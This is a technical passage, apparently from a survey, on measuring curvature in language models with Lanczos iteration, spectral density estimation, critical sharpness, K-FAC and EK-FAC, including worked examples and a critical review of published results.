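Rounding errors keep the Lanczos vectors from staying perpendicular. Each new vector has a tiny component along directions the algorithm has already found, and further multiplications by H magnify that component most where the eigenvalue is largest. After enough steps, the algorithm finds the same eigenvalue again and reports a duplicate, called a "ghost". A researcher counting sharp directions would then count some of them twice.

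Granziol ran 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without a correction for this. Without the correction, the spectrum kept its overall shape but already contained several ghosts. Granziol therefore advises fewer than 20 uncorrected steps and often uses 10. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that in a much smaller model, the plain recurrence quickly lost accuracy around step 100, and that higher numerical precision did not help.

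The correction is reorthogonalization, which subtracts from each new vector its components along all the earlier vectors instead of only the last two. It takes little time. When Granziol and Juarev timed eight steps with reorthogonalization on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, everything other than the Hessian-vector products added 1.8% to the running time.

Memory is the obstacle, because all the earlier vectors have to be stored. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one vector in float32 takes 28 GB. A hundred take 2.8 TB, the memory of 35 accelerators with 80 GB each. The plain recurrence needs only the last two vectors and the product in progress, which take 84 GB in total.

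Storing the vectors in bfloat16 would halve the storage requirement. Granziol and Juarev tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 1,000 texts from its training set, the Pile. They reorthogonalized at every step and kept the dot products and the entries of T in float32. The bfloat16 and float32 vectors gave nearly the same spectra, apart from a slight broadening of the largest eigenvalues at one step size. Granziol and Juarev conclude that bfloat16 storage is sufficient.

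However, Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored their vectors in float16, which is more precise than bfloat16 for numbers of this size. They ran 1,200 steps to measure eigenvalues a million times smaller than the largest, whereas Granziol and Juarev compared plots in which a few large eigenvalues stand apart from the rest. Bfloat16 is probably precise enough for those plots but not for measuring such small eigenvalues.

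### From a few probes to a spectral density

The Hessian of a billion-parameter model has a billion eigenvalues, too many to compute individually. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) estimates how many of them lie in each range by applying Hutchinson's trace estimator to a function of the Hessian instead of the Hessian itself.

Let f be a narrow bell curve centred on some value t, and let f(H) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as H but with each eigenvalue λ replaced by f(λ). The trace of f(H) then counts the eigenvalues near t. Dividing it by the number of parameters P gives the spectral density at t, blurred by the width of the curve. For a random probe v of length 1 with eigenvectors uᵢ,

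vᵀf(H)v = Σᵢ (v·uᵢ)² f(λᵢ)

On average each (v·uᵢ)² is 1/P, so the average of vᵀf(H)v is the density. The sum has P terms, but Lanczos iteration replaces it with one that has only m terms:

vᵀf(H)v ≈ Σₖ ωₖ f(θₖ)

The θₖ are the Ritz values from a run that starts at v. The weight ωₖ is the square of the first entry of T's corresponding eigenvector. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explain in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* that this replacement is exact when f is a polynomial of degree at most 2m − 1, and accurate when f is close to such a polynomial. Approximating a narrower bell curve requires a higher-degree polynomial, so resolving finer detail takes more steps.

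In the three-weight network, the start vector (1, 0, 0) has squared components of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.07 along the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 11.685, −2 and −0.685, respectively. Two Lanczos steps give Ritz values of 11.668, with weight 0.43, and −1.868, with weight 0.57. The second Ritz value represents both negative eigenvalues and has their combined weight, and in a large model a single Ritz value may represent billions of eigenvalues.

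Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. With 80 Lanczos steps, the replacement was accurate to 14 decimal places. With ten probes and 90 steps each, the estimated density differed from the true one by a total of 0.0012, where the density integrates to 1. They reorthogonalized at every step, as did *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020).

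Few probes are needed because a random vector in a large model already averages over very many eigenvectors. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the main part of the error shrinks as 1/√(kP) for k probes and P parameters. Meterez and colleagues used a single random probe for each matrix. This averaging does not improve the estimated weight of an isolated eigenvalue. The eigenvalue's position can be accurate, but with one probe its weight comes from a single squared component of the random vector, which has an average of 1/P and a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

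The spectral density can show positive and negative eigenvalues that largely cancel in the trace. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found that, after dividing by the number of parameters, the positive eigenvalues summed to 0.449 and the negative ones to −0.434. The trace, divided the same way, would give only their sum, 0.015.

### Spectra of language models

The number of steps limits how small an eigenvalue Lanczos iteration can resolve. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. The range is smaller for the full Hessian because the algorithm must first resolve both large positive and large negative eigenvalues, which they say effectively halves m.

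| Source | Parameters | Steps | All vectors in float32 | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | 0.75 TB | 1/1,440,000 |
| Granziol | 12 billion | 20 | 0.9 TB | 1/400 |
| Granziol | 70 billion | 10 | 2.8 TB | 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | 4.8 TB | 1/100 |

Only Meterez and colleagues stored all the vectors, on 16 GPUs. They trained their model on 3 billion tokens of web text and measured both the Hessian and the GGN, each with and without the rescaling that the Adam optimizer applies to the weights. The spectrum often had roughly as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in the vocabulary (8,192), followed by a power-law tail in which the i-th largest eigenvalue was proportional to about 1/i for the GGN and 1/i^0.65 for the Hessian. Without the rescaling, the largest eigenvalues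 of the two matrices always matched, which suggests that the residual term mainly affects the smaller eigenvalues.

Granziol and Juarev looked at how the Hessian spectrum of Pythia-160M depends on ε, the step size in the difference of gradients. With ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the separation disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Someone who tried only 10⁻⁵ or only 10⁻² might conclude that the model has no directions of unusually high curvature.

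The useful range is also lower than the 10⁻³ to 10⁻² that the error formula gives for float32 if the gradient and its third derivative have similar lengths. A best step of 10⁻⁴ would mean that the third derivative is about 100,000 times longer than the gradient. For a new model, trying several step sizes is therefore safer than taking one from the formula.

The spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was also fairly consistent between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Granziol and Juarev take this as a sign that curvature becomes more stable as models grow, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. They also increased the amount of text thirtyfold for Pythia-160M, and the spectrum did not change meaningfully.

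The choice of text matters more in Granziol's results for Pythia-12B. With more text from the Pile, the model's training data, the large negative eigenvalues disappeared. With more Wikipedia text, they shrank but remained. Granziol treats the Wikipedia text as new to the model, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the results don't cleanly compare familiar with unfamiliar text.

### What ten steps can resolve

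Granziol lists all ten Ritz values for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from a larger one. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, nine of them range from −82,222 to 21,408 and together have the weight of about 50 directions. The tenth, 0.0145, represents all the remaining directions. On news text, the corresponding value is 0.0000011. Multiplying these two values by 70 billion implies a trace of about a billion on WikiText and on the order of 100,000 on news text.

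Granziol expects that another random start vector would usually bring the first value close to zero. But according to the variance formula for Hutchinson's estimator, a new start vector should change the implied trace by only about 200,000. Rounding error in the products is a more likely cause, unless the curvature does differ that much between the two kinds of text. Granziol also leaves open whether the Hessian has many eigenvalues of exactly zero or only very small ones. Ten Lanczos steps cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to Bushnaq and colleagues, who take a zero eigenvalue to mark a direction that the model does not use.

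The largest model analyzed this way so far is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev ran ten Lanczos steps on it, using WikiText cut into sequences of 64 tokens and ε = 10⁻⁴. A single float32 vector for this model takes 480 GB, so they kept only the vectors that the recurrence needs and did not reorthogonalize. By the rule of thumb, ten steps can't separate eigenvalues below 1% of the largest, or below 4% if the negative end halves the effective number of steps. Smaller eigenvalues merge into a peak near zero.

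The plot shows very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev infer that the model has not memorized the text and suggest a possible connection with hallucination. But they call the plot "only indicative", because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data, and they lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with different amounts of text. A simpler explanation for the negative eigenvalues is that OpenAI tuned this model for reasoning and conversation, so it is unlikely to be near a minimum of the loss on short fragments of Wikipedia. Such fragments also provide little of the earlier context that some circuits, such as the induction circuit, depend on.

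Granziol and Juarev see no obvious sign of low-precision errors in the plot. The theorem they cite in support assumes that the errors in successive products are independent and average to zero, which isn't true of the truncation error from a finite step. The plot shows that the computation can run at this size, but no more accurate spectrum exists yet to compare it with.

### Eigenvectors and densities

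Lanczos iteration can estimate individual eigenvectors of the Hessian and the density of its eigenvalues. An eigenvector assigns a number to every weight in the model, so it can show which weights in different layers contribute to the same direction of curvature. The density covers the whole spectrum but does not identify any weights. For example, the Hessian of the three-weight network has the same density as a diagonal matrix with entries 11.685, −0.685 and −2, which contains no interactions between layers.

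Lanczos iteration is practical for computing only a few eigenvectors of a large model's Hessian. Meterez and colleagues found 8,192 large eigenvalues in their small model, and separating that many would take at least 8,192 steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, storing the vectors would take about 230 TB. Some applications can work with fewer vectors. For example, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2022) used Arnoldi iteration, a closely related method, to trace predictions back to training examples in models with several hundred million parameters.

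Meterez and colleagues also used their stored vectors to measure how much of each estimated eigenvector lay in each type of weight matrix. For models trained with small and medium batches, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues lay mostly in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream state into logits. The other eigenvectors appeared to be spread over all types of matrix, roughly in proportion to their parameter counts.

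In the crowded part of the spectrum, each estimated eigenvector is a blend of many true ones, mixed in the same proportions as in the random start vector. Such a blend would look evenly spread across the network even if every true eigenvector lay in a single matrix, so the second result is not evidence that most eigenvectors span the whole network. Individual estimates are reliable only where the eigenvalues are well separated, and even those eigenvectors may not correspond to mechanisms.

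### Critical sharpness

The largest eigenvalue, often called the sharpness, also limits the learning rate. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid Hessian-vector products by inferring sharpness from the learning rate at which training becomes unstable. They object that eigenvalue solvers can take hundreds of steps and that fast attention software often lacks the second derivatives an exact product needs.

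Their measure, critical sharpness, is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would increase the loss. To find that learning rate, they double or halve the size of the optimizer's proposed update until they have one step that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then narrow the interval by bisection. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no additional gradients.

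If the loss is quadratic and the update follows the gradient g, critical sharpness equals gᵀHg / gᵀg. This is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and it is close to it only if the gradient points mostly along the top eigenvector. In the two-weight network at (1, 2), the gradient is (2, 1) and the average is 5.8, just below the largest eigenvalue of 5.85. The actual loss starts to exceed its original value at a learning rate of 0.5, so the critical sharpness is 2/0.5 = 4. This is lower than 5.8 because a step this long leaves the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

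In small language models, critical sharpness followed the same trends as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling. The match was worse in an image classifier trained on all its data at every step, where the largest eigenvalue rose steadily while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped. Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. It fell quickly at the start of training, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pre-training and a later stage of 50 billion tokens. Given the results in smaller language models, it is plausible that the largest eigenvalue rose as well, but critical sharpness does not measure it directly and gives no eigenvector.

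The same search can use one loss to choose the update and another to test it. Kalra and colleagues computed updates for OLMo-2 7B from mixtures of mathematical and general text, then measured how far they could move the model along each update before its loss on general text or on several other tasks increased. Mixtures with about 70% general text allowed the longest step. When they trained the model on such mixtures for a billion tokens, about 60% general text gave the best balance between improving at mathematics and keeping general knowledge.

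## Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC)

Lanczos iteration uses the true Hessian but can separate only a few of its eigenvectors in a large model. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) provides a complete set, but less accurately. It approximates each weight matrix's block of the Hessian as a Kronecker product of two matrices small enough to store, invert and decompose fully. Martens and Grosse developed it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to speed up training, where an optimizer multiplies the gradient by an approximate inverse of the curvature.

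### The gradient of one weight matrix

Suppose a weight matrix W maps one token's activation vector a to s = Wa, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. (Until now, g has meant the gradient with respect to all the parameters.) The entry Wᵢⱼ multiplies aⱼ, and the product is added to sᵢ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product gaᵀ.

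If a = (1, 2) and g = (3, 4), the gradient has rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). Stacking its columns gives (3, 4, 6, 8), which is the Kronecker product a ⊗ g: g multiplied by each entry of a in turn. For matrices, A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with that entry times B. If A has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), then A ⊗ B has rows (2, 0, 1, 0), (0, 6, 0, 3), (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 6).

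The Fisher matrix's block for W is the average outer product of the stacked gradient with itself:

E[(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ] = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

The average runs over inputs and over labels drawn from the model. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ G

A describes which activations are large and which occur together, and G does the same for the backpropagated gradients.

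The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of each eigenvalue of one factor with each eigenvalue of the other. In the numerical example, A has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and B has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so A ⊗ B has eigenvalues 3, 9, 1 and 3. If u is an eigenvector of A and v is an eigenvector of G, then u ⊗ v is an eigenvector of A ⊗ G. As a change to W, it is the matrix vuᵀ, which depends only on the input's component along u and changes the output only along v. Decomposing the two small factors therefore gives a full set of eigenvectors for the approximate block, but they all have this rank-one form whether or not the true eigenvectors do.

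The two factors need far less memory than the exact block. Each feed-forward matrix in Llama 2 7B measures 4,096 by 11,008 and has 45 million weights. Its exact block has 2 × 10¹⁵ entries and would take up about 8 petabytes in float32. The factors are square matrices with sides of 4,096 and 11,008, and together they take up about 0.55 GB, three times as much as the weights. For all the attention and feed-forward matrices in the model's 32 layers, the factors take up about 70 GB.

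### Four approximations

K-FAC for a language model involves four approximations:

1. The GGN, which for cross-entropy equals the Fisher matrix, replaces the Hessian.
2. Each weight matrix gets its own block, and every block that pairs two different matrices becomes zero.
3. The average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ becomes a product of two averages, as if activations and gradients were independent.
4. A rule decides how to treat the many tokens that share each weight matrix.

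*Modular Block-diagonal Curvature Approximations for Feedforward Architectures* (Dangel, Harmeling and Hennig, 2020) shows that, for a matrix W that acts once on one input, the exact Hessian block is aaᵀ ⊗ Hₛ, where Hₛ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to s. Replacing the Hessian with the GGN changes only Hₛ, by leaving out the curvature of the layers after W. In a plain ReLU network, the GGN block equals the exact block, but transformers also contain softmax and normalization, so their blocks can differ even if their feed-forward layers use ReLU.

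The block-diagonal approximation is exact only if the gradients of different weight matrices are uncorrelated. Martens and Grosse, who did not claim this, first approximated every block of the Fisher matrix as a Kronecker product, including the cross-layer blocks, but knew of no efficient way to invert the result. They therefore argued that the *inverse* of the Fisher matrix should be nearly block-diagonal. An entry of the inverse measures how much one weight's gradient helps to predict another's when all the other gradients are known. The most helpful gradients will usually be those in the same layer, even if gradients in different layers are strongly correlated.

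Martens and Grosse tested the block-diagonal approximation on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 20 units. It was reasonably good for the inverse of the curvature matrix but, in their words, "rather poor" for the matrix itself. An optimizer needs the inverse, which is largest along the directions of lowest curvature. Interpretability researchers who look for shared mechanisms want the directions of highest curvature, so the original justification for the block-diagonal form does not cover their use.

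### When activations and gradients are related

Averaging activations and gradients separately is exact if the products of activations *a* are uncorrelated with the products of gradients *g*. This holds for a single example with one set of activations. It also holds for a purely linear network trained with squared error, because the covariance of *g* is then the same for every input (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023, *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*). With cross-entropy it fails even for a single linear layer, because the covariance of *g* depends on the predicted probabilities, which depend on *a*.

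To see what happens when the input a and the output gradient g are related, suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix, and let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The text is French with probability 0.6, in which case a = g = e₁, and English with probability 0.4, in which case a = g = e₂. The weight from the first input to the first output then matters only for French, and the weight from the second input to the second output matters only for English. The other two weights never affect the loss, because the gradient at their output is zero whenever their input is active.

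| Weight | Exact curvature | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| French input to French output | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| French input to English output | 0 | 0.24 |
| English input to French output | 0 | 0.24 |
| English input to English output | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Both A and G have 0.6 and 0.4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so K-FAC's eigenvalues are 0.6 × 0.6, 0.6 × 0.4, 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.4. Their sum is correct, but K-FAC assigns almost half of it to weights the network does not use. Someone looking for unused directions, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, would find none. The eigenvectors are correct here, and EK-FAC, an extension of K-FAC, would correct the eigenvalues by re-estimating them from data.

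Hong and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms, writing that K-FAC cannot represent weights that rarely activate and also rarely receive large gradients, or input patterns that produce large activations and large errors together. Both cases are likely in a language model, where many features are active only on particular kinds of text.

Martens and Grosse give an exact formula for the error. For two weights with activations a₁ and a₂ and gradients g₁ and g₂, it is

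κ(a₁, a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₁] κ(a₂, g₁, g₂) + E[a₂] κ(a₁, g₁, g₂)

where κ is a cumulant, a measure of how far several variables interact beyond what their pairwise relationships explain. Cumulants of three or more variables are zero if the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, so K-FAC is accurate if activations and gradients are close to Gaussian. They are not in the French and English example, where each takes only two values.

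In the small digit classifier, the absolute errors over all pairs of weights in the middle four layers added up to 2,894, against an upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the cumulants. The cumulants predict the size of the error fairly well, but neither number is measured relative to the size of the Fisher matrix, so they don't show that the error is small. Martens and Grosse call the separate averaging "a major approximation" and say it is unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions, though they found it captured the coarse structure of the matrix.

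### Tokens that share weights

The derivation so far applies W to one token, but a language model applies it at every position in a text. The gradient for a text with R positions is the sum of R outer products, g₁a₁ᵀ + … + g_Ra_Rᵀ. Its outer product with itself is a sum of Kronecker products, one for every pair of positions, and such a sum is not generally a single Kronecker product.

Eschenhagen and colleagues distinguish two ways to deal with this. K-FAC-expand treats each position as a separate example and drops every term that pairs two different positions. K-FAC-reduce sums the activations and the gradients separately over all positions, then forms the outer products. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes K-FAC-expand as flattening the positions into the batch.

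Suppose W is a single weight applied at two positions that both affect one prediction. If the output curvature is 1, the exact curvature is (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂)², where g now stands for the derivative of the output.

| a₁, a₂ | g₁, g₂ | Exact | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Expand gives the same curvature estimate whether the two uses of the weight reinforce or cancel each other. Reduce is correct when the activations are the same at both positions, but it can miss all the curvature when they differ.

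For a purely linear network with squared error, each version is exact in one setting. Expand is exact if every position has its own loss that depends only on that position. Reduce is exact if the network sums or averages the positions before making a single prediction, as some image classifiers do.

Eschenhagen and colleagues point out that expand is inexact even for very simple transformers, because attention lets each prediction depend on many positions. The induction head's key matrix, for example, acts on every earlier position, and softmax divides attention among them. When the model predicts the token after the second "Alice", a change to the key matrix can raise the score at "Moreau" and at other positions. The effect on the prediction depends on all these scores together, and expand drops the terms that pair them. Expand looks like the natural choice for a language model because there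 is a loss at every position, and earlier work on language models used it, mostly without discussion.

Implementations also differ in scale. Eschenhagen and colleagues divide the sum for A by the total number of tokens. Earlier transformer work divided it by the number of texts, which gives a result R times larger and would turn every 2 under expand in the table into a 4. The choice affects any comparison with the true curvature, but not the ranking of directions if all texts have the same length.

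Reduce is faster than expand because it stores one summed vector per text instead of one vector per position. On nanoGPT, a small language model, it took 70% as long. The two versions performed about equally well as optimizers. A vision transformer reached its target accuracy in about 87,000 steps with expand and 93,000 with reduce, compared with 122,000 for a standard optimizer. These results are only weak evidence of which version describes the curvature better, because an optimizer can make good progress with a rough estimate.

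### Inversion and damping

Training and influence functions need the inverse of the curvature matrix, and this is where the Kronecker form helps most. The inverse of A ⊗ G is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so only the factors need inverting. For the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix this takes about 10¹² operations instead of about 10²³. Applying the inverse is also simple. If V is a gradient with the same shape as W, the result is

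G⁻¹VA⁻¹

and no matrix larger than the factors or W ever appears.

Inversion turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest ones, so an eigenvalue that is nearly zero by chance can dominate the result. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. But A ⊗ G + λI is no longer a single Kronecker product. Martens and Grosse therefore damp the factors separately:

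(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (G + (√λ/π) I)

K-FAC sets π² to the average eigenvalue of A divided by the average eigenvalue of G, so each factor is damped in proportion to its average eigenvalue.

Damping the factors is stronger than ordinary damping, which adds λ to the eigenvalues of their product. In the French and English example with λ = 0.01, π is 1, and each factor's eigenvalues rise from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.5. Their products are 0.49, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.25, whereas ordinary damping gives 0.37, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.17. Martens and Grosse found that damping the factors often worked better than the exact version, but they were not sure why.

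Martens and Grosse also could not find a value of λ that made K-FAC train well with ordinary damping alone. They suggest that λ had to be large to compensate for K-FAC's errors, and that a large λ masked the small eigenvalues. So they used K-FAC only to propose a step, and set the step's length using one matrix-vector product with the exact Fisher matrix. Without this correction, the proposed steps in a test on an autoencoder lowered the loss only when the damping was very strong. A K-FAC step can therefore point in a useful direction even when K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along it is wrong.

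Ranking directions by curvature doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix, so it needs no damping. But errors in K-FAC's curvature estimates matter more for ranking, because no later step corrects them.

### A head in four blocks

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Eschenhagen and colleagues treat each matrix as a separate linear layer, so K-FAC gives each one its own block. The approximation therefore discards interactions between the matrices of a single head as well as between layers.

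Those interactions are strong because the query and key matrices act only through their product, like the weights of the two-weight network. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, every entry of that network's GGN is 1, so the curvature is 2 when both weights rise equally and 0 when one rises as much as the other falls. K-FAC keeps only the diagonal entries, which makes the curvature 1 in both directions, even though the second direction leaves the output almost unchanged.

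The block boundaries also depend on the software. Many programs store the query weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix. K-FAC then keeps interactions between the query weights of different heads but drops those between the query and key weights of the same head. Some programs, including nanoGPT, store the query, key and value weights in one matrix, which puts all three in one block.

K-FAC's block for each matrix still depends on the rest of the network. The earlier layers produce a, and g reaches W after passing back through the later layers. In the two-weight network at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the block for w₁ is 4 because the gradient passes through w₂, and doubling w₂ would make it 16. Here K-FAC gets both diagonal blocks of the GGN exactly but loses the off-diagonal entry of 2, which is the interaction between the layers.

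In the induction circuit, the previous-token head writes a trace of "Alice" into the residual stream. This trace is part of the input to the induction head's key matrix, so it contributes to A. The key matrix's block can therefore show that the model is sensitive to how the matrix reads the trace, but not which head wrote it or what happens when the weights of both heads change together.

### The best single Kronecker product

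K-FAC's factors are easy to compute, but their Kronecker product is not generally the closest one to the true block. *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* (Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the two factors that minimize the sum of squared errors over all entries. The method rearranges the block's entries in a known way that turns any Kronecker product into an outer product of two vectors. The largest singular value of the rearranged matrix and its two singular vectors then give the best fit.

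The rearranged matrix is as large as the original, so Chekalina and colleagues never form it. They find its singular vectors with a version of Lanczos iteration, in which each matrix-vector product needs only the sum of MᵢᵀZMᵢ over batches, where Mᵢ is the gradient of W on batch i and Z is a matrix of matching size. One matrix of 45 million weights in Llama 2 7B took 183 seconds, and one of 71 million in the 13-billion-parameter version took 313 seconds. At this rate, the 96 feed-forward matrices of the smaller model would take about five hours. The method starts from whole gradients, so it can keep the terms that pair different tokens, which K-FAC-expand discards.

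The Kronecker product that fits most closely can be less useful than one that fits less well. In the French and English example, the best single Kronecker product has eigenvalues 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. Its squared errors add up to 0.16, compared with 0.23 for K-FAC, but it omits the English case. Chekalina and colleagues found that some factors for language models were singular (they had eigenvalues of zero) and had to add a correction before using them.

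Chekalina and colleagues also found that the singular values fell slowly for some layers of Llama 2 7B, so one Kronecker product may miss a noticeable part of the curvature. K-FAC has the same limit because it uses a single Kronecker product, which can't fit better than the best one. However, some of the slow decline may be noise, because they averaged the gradients of 9,600 text samples into 75 batches, and a matrix built from 75 gradients has at most 75 nonzero eigenvalues. Another weakness is that they used the correct labels, which gives the empirical Fisher.

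They test the factors by using them to compress a model. They replace each weight matrix with a product of two thinner matrices, chosen to raise the loss as little as possible according to the approximate curvature. After they removed 20% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 63% to 53%. With a similar method that uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, it fell to 35%.

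In an ablation on Llama 2 7B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 6.94 on WikiText before compression. With 10% of the parameters removed, it was 8.77 using the full factors, 8.85 using only their off-diagonal entries and 10.94 using only their diagonal entries. Interactions between weights in the same matrix therefore carry most of the useful information, at least for compression. None of the methods in the comparison used K-FAC's own factors, so it is not clear how much the closer fit adds.

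When Chekalina and colleagues write in their conference slides that "the full Hessian needs to be considered", they mean all the entries of one layer's block. Their method compresses each layer independently, and they name the lack of coordination between layers as a key limitation. They compared it with Basis Sharing, which compresses several layers together by exploiting similarities between their weights. On Llama 3.1 8B with 20% of the parameters removed, Basis Sharing had slightly lower average accuracy (52%) but better perplexity on WikiText (18.5 against 22.6). Basis Sharing does not use the Fisher matrix, so the comparison does not measure how much cross-layer curvature would help.

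## Eigenvalue correction (EK-FAC)

K-FAC multiplies two averages to get each eigenvalue, and in the French and English example this assigned almost half of the curvature to weights that never affect the loss. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep K-FAC's eigenvectors but measure the curvature along each of them from data. Their method, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC or EK-FAC, has three steps for each weight matrix W:

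1. Compute K-FAC's factors A and G, and find the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of A and v₁, v₂, … of G.
2. For each example, compute the gradient D of the loss with respect to W and rotate it into K-FAC's basis. Its component along the direction vᵢuⱼᵀ is vᵢᵀDuⱼ.
3. Square each component and average the squares over the examples. This mean square, sᵢⱼ, replaces the product of the two eigenvalues.

For a single token, D is gaᵀ, so the component is (vᵢ·g)(uⱼ·a). The two methods then differ only in whether they multiply or average first:

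- EK-FAC: E[(vᵢ·g)² (uⱼ·a)²]
- K-FAC: E[(vᵢ·g)²] E[(uⱼ·a)²]

In the French and English example, the eigenvectors of both factors are e₁ and e₂. The gradient of a French text is 1 along the weight from the French input to the French output and 0 along the other three. The gradient of an English text is nonzero only along the weight from the English input to the English output. The mean squares are therefore 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.4, which are the exact curvatures. Someone looking for unused directions would now find both.

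EK-FAC has to square each example's gradient before averaging. One of George and colleagues' two variants instead squares the average gradient of a small batch, which avoids computing a gradient for every example. But gradients from different examples partly cancel in the average, so the eigenvalues shrink as the batch grows.

### The best diagonal in K-FAC's basis

George and colleagues prove that, with K-FAC's eigenvectors fixed, the mean squares sᵢⱼ are the eigenvalues that bring the approximation closest to the true block, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. Rotating a matrix into K-FAC's basis doesn't change this sum, so the error can be computed there. In that basis the approximation is diagonal, so its eigenvalues affect only the errors on the diagonal. The true block's diagonal entries are exactly the sᵢⱼ, so using them as eigenvalues removes all of those errors.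 K-FAC is diagonal in the same basis, so it can at best do equally well.

EK-FAC's eigenvalues also add up to the trace of the true block, because rotating a gradient doesn't change its length. K-FAC gets this total right only if the squared lengths of a and g are uncorrelated.

The remaining error comes from the off-diagonal entries in K-FAC's basis. Each is the average product of two components of the same gradient, so it is large when both components tend to be large on the same examples and their product usually has the same sign. George and colleagues plotted these correlations for 250 weights in one layer of a small digit classifier. The correlations were much weaker in K-FAC's basis than between the raw weights, which is encouraging but covers very little of even a small network. Hong and colleagues traced most of K-FAC's error in many of their small networks to its eigenvalues, but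 they note that EK-FAC only rescales K-FAC's directions and cannot rotate them towards the true eigenvectors.

The proof applies only to the block itself, and George and colleagues warn that a better approximation of a matrix may not give a better approximation of its inverse. Mistaking an eigenvalue of 0.001 for 0.002 adds only a millionth to the squared error but halves the corresponding eigenvalue of the inverse. The guarantee is therefore more useful for finding directions of high curvature than for training or influence functions, which use the inverse.

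EK-FAC also depends on K-FAC finding a good basis, which can fail when a factor has equal eigenvalues. Suppose French and English are equally common. Both factors are then multiples of the identity matrix, so any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid set of eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors are e₁ and e₂, EK-FAC is still exact. If they are at 45 degrees to e₁ and e₂, every gradient has a squared component of 0.25 along all four directions, so EK-FAC gives four eigenvalues of 0.25, the same as K-FAC. In a factor with thousands of rows, many eigenvalues are probably close together, and small sampling errors can then determine the basis.

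### Tokens that act together

In a language model, D is a sum of outer products, one per token. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adapt EK-FAC to this case. They compute A and G as if the tokens were independent, as in K-FAC-expand, but measure the eigenvalues using the summed gradient D.

The eigenvalue correction removes part of the error that expand introduces. For the single weight applied at two positions, EK-FAC gives the exact curvature in all three cases, because there is only one direction to measure.

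In a larger matrix, the size of the correction varies with the direction. Grosse and colleagues note that the mean square of the sum of the gradients at T tokens is T times that of one token if the gradients are independent, and T² times if they are identical. They expect directions related to grammar to be closer to the first case and directions related to a text's overall topic closer to the second. For texts of 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512, so the expand approximation could badly underrate a topic direction relative to a grammar direction.

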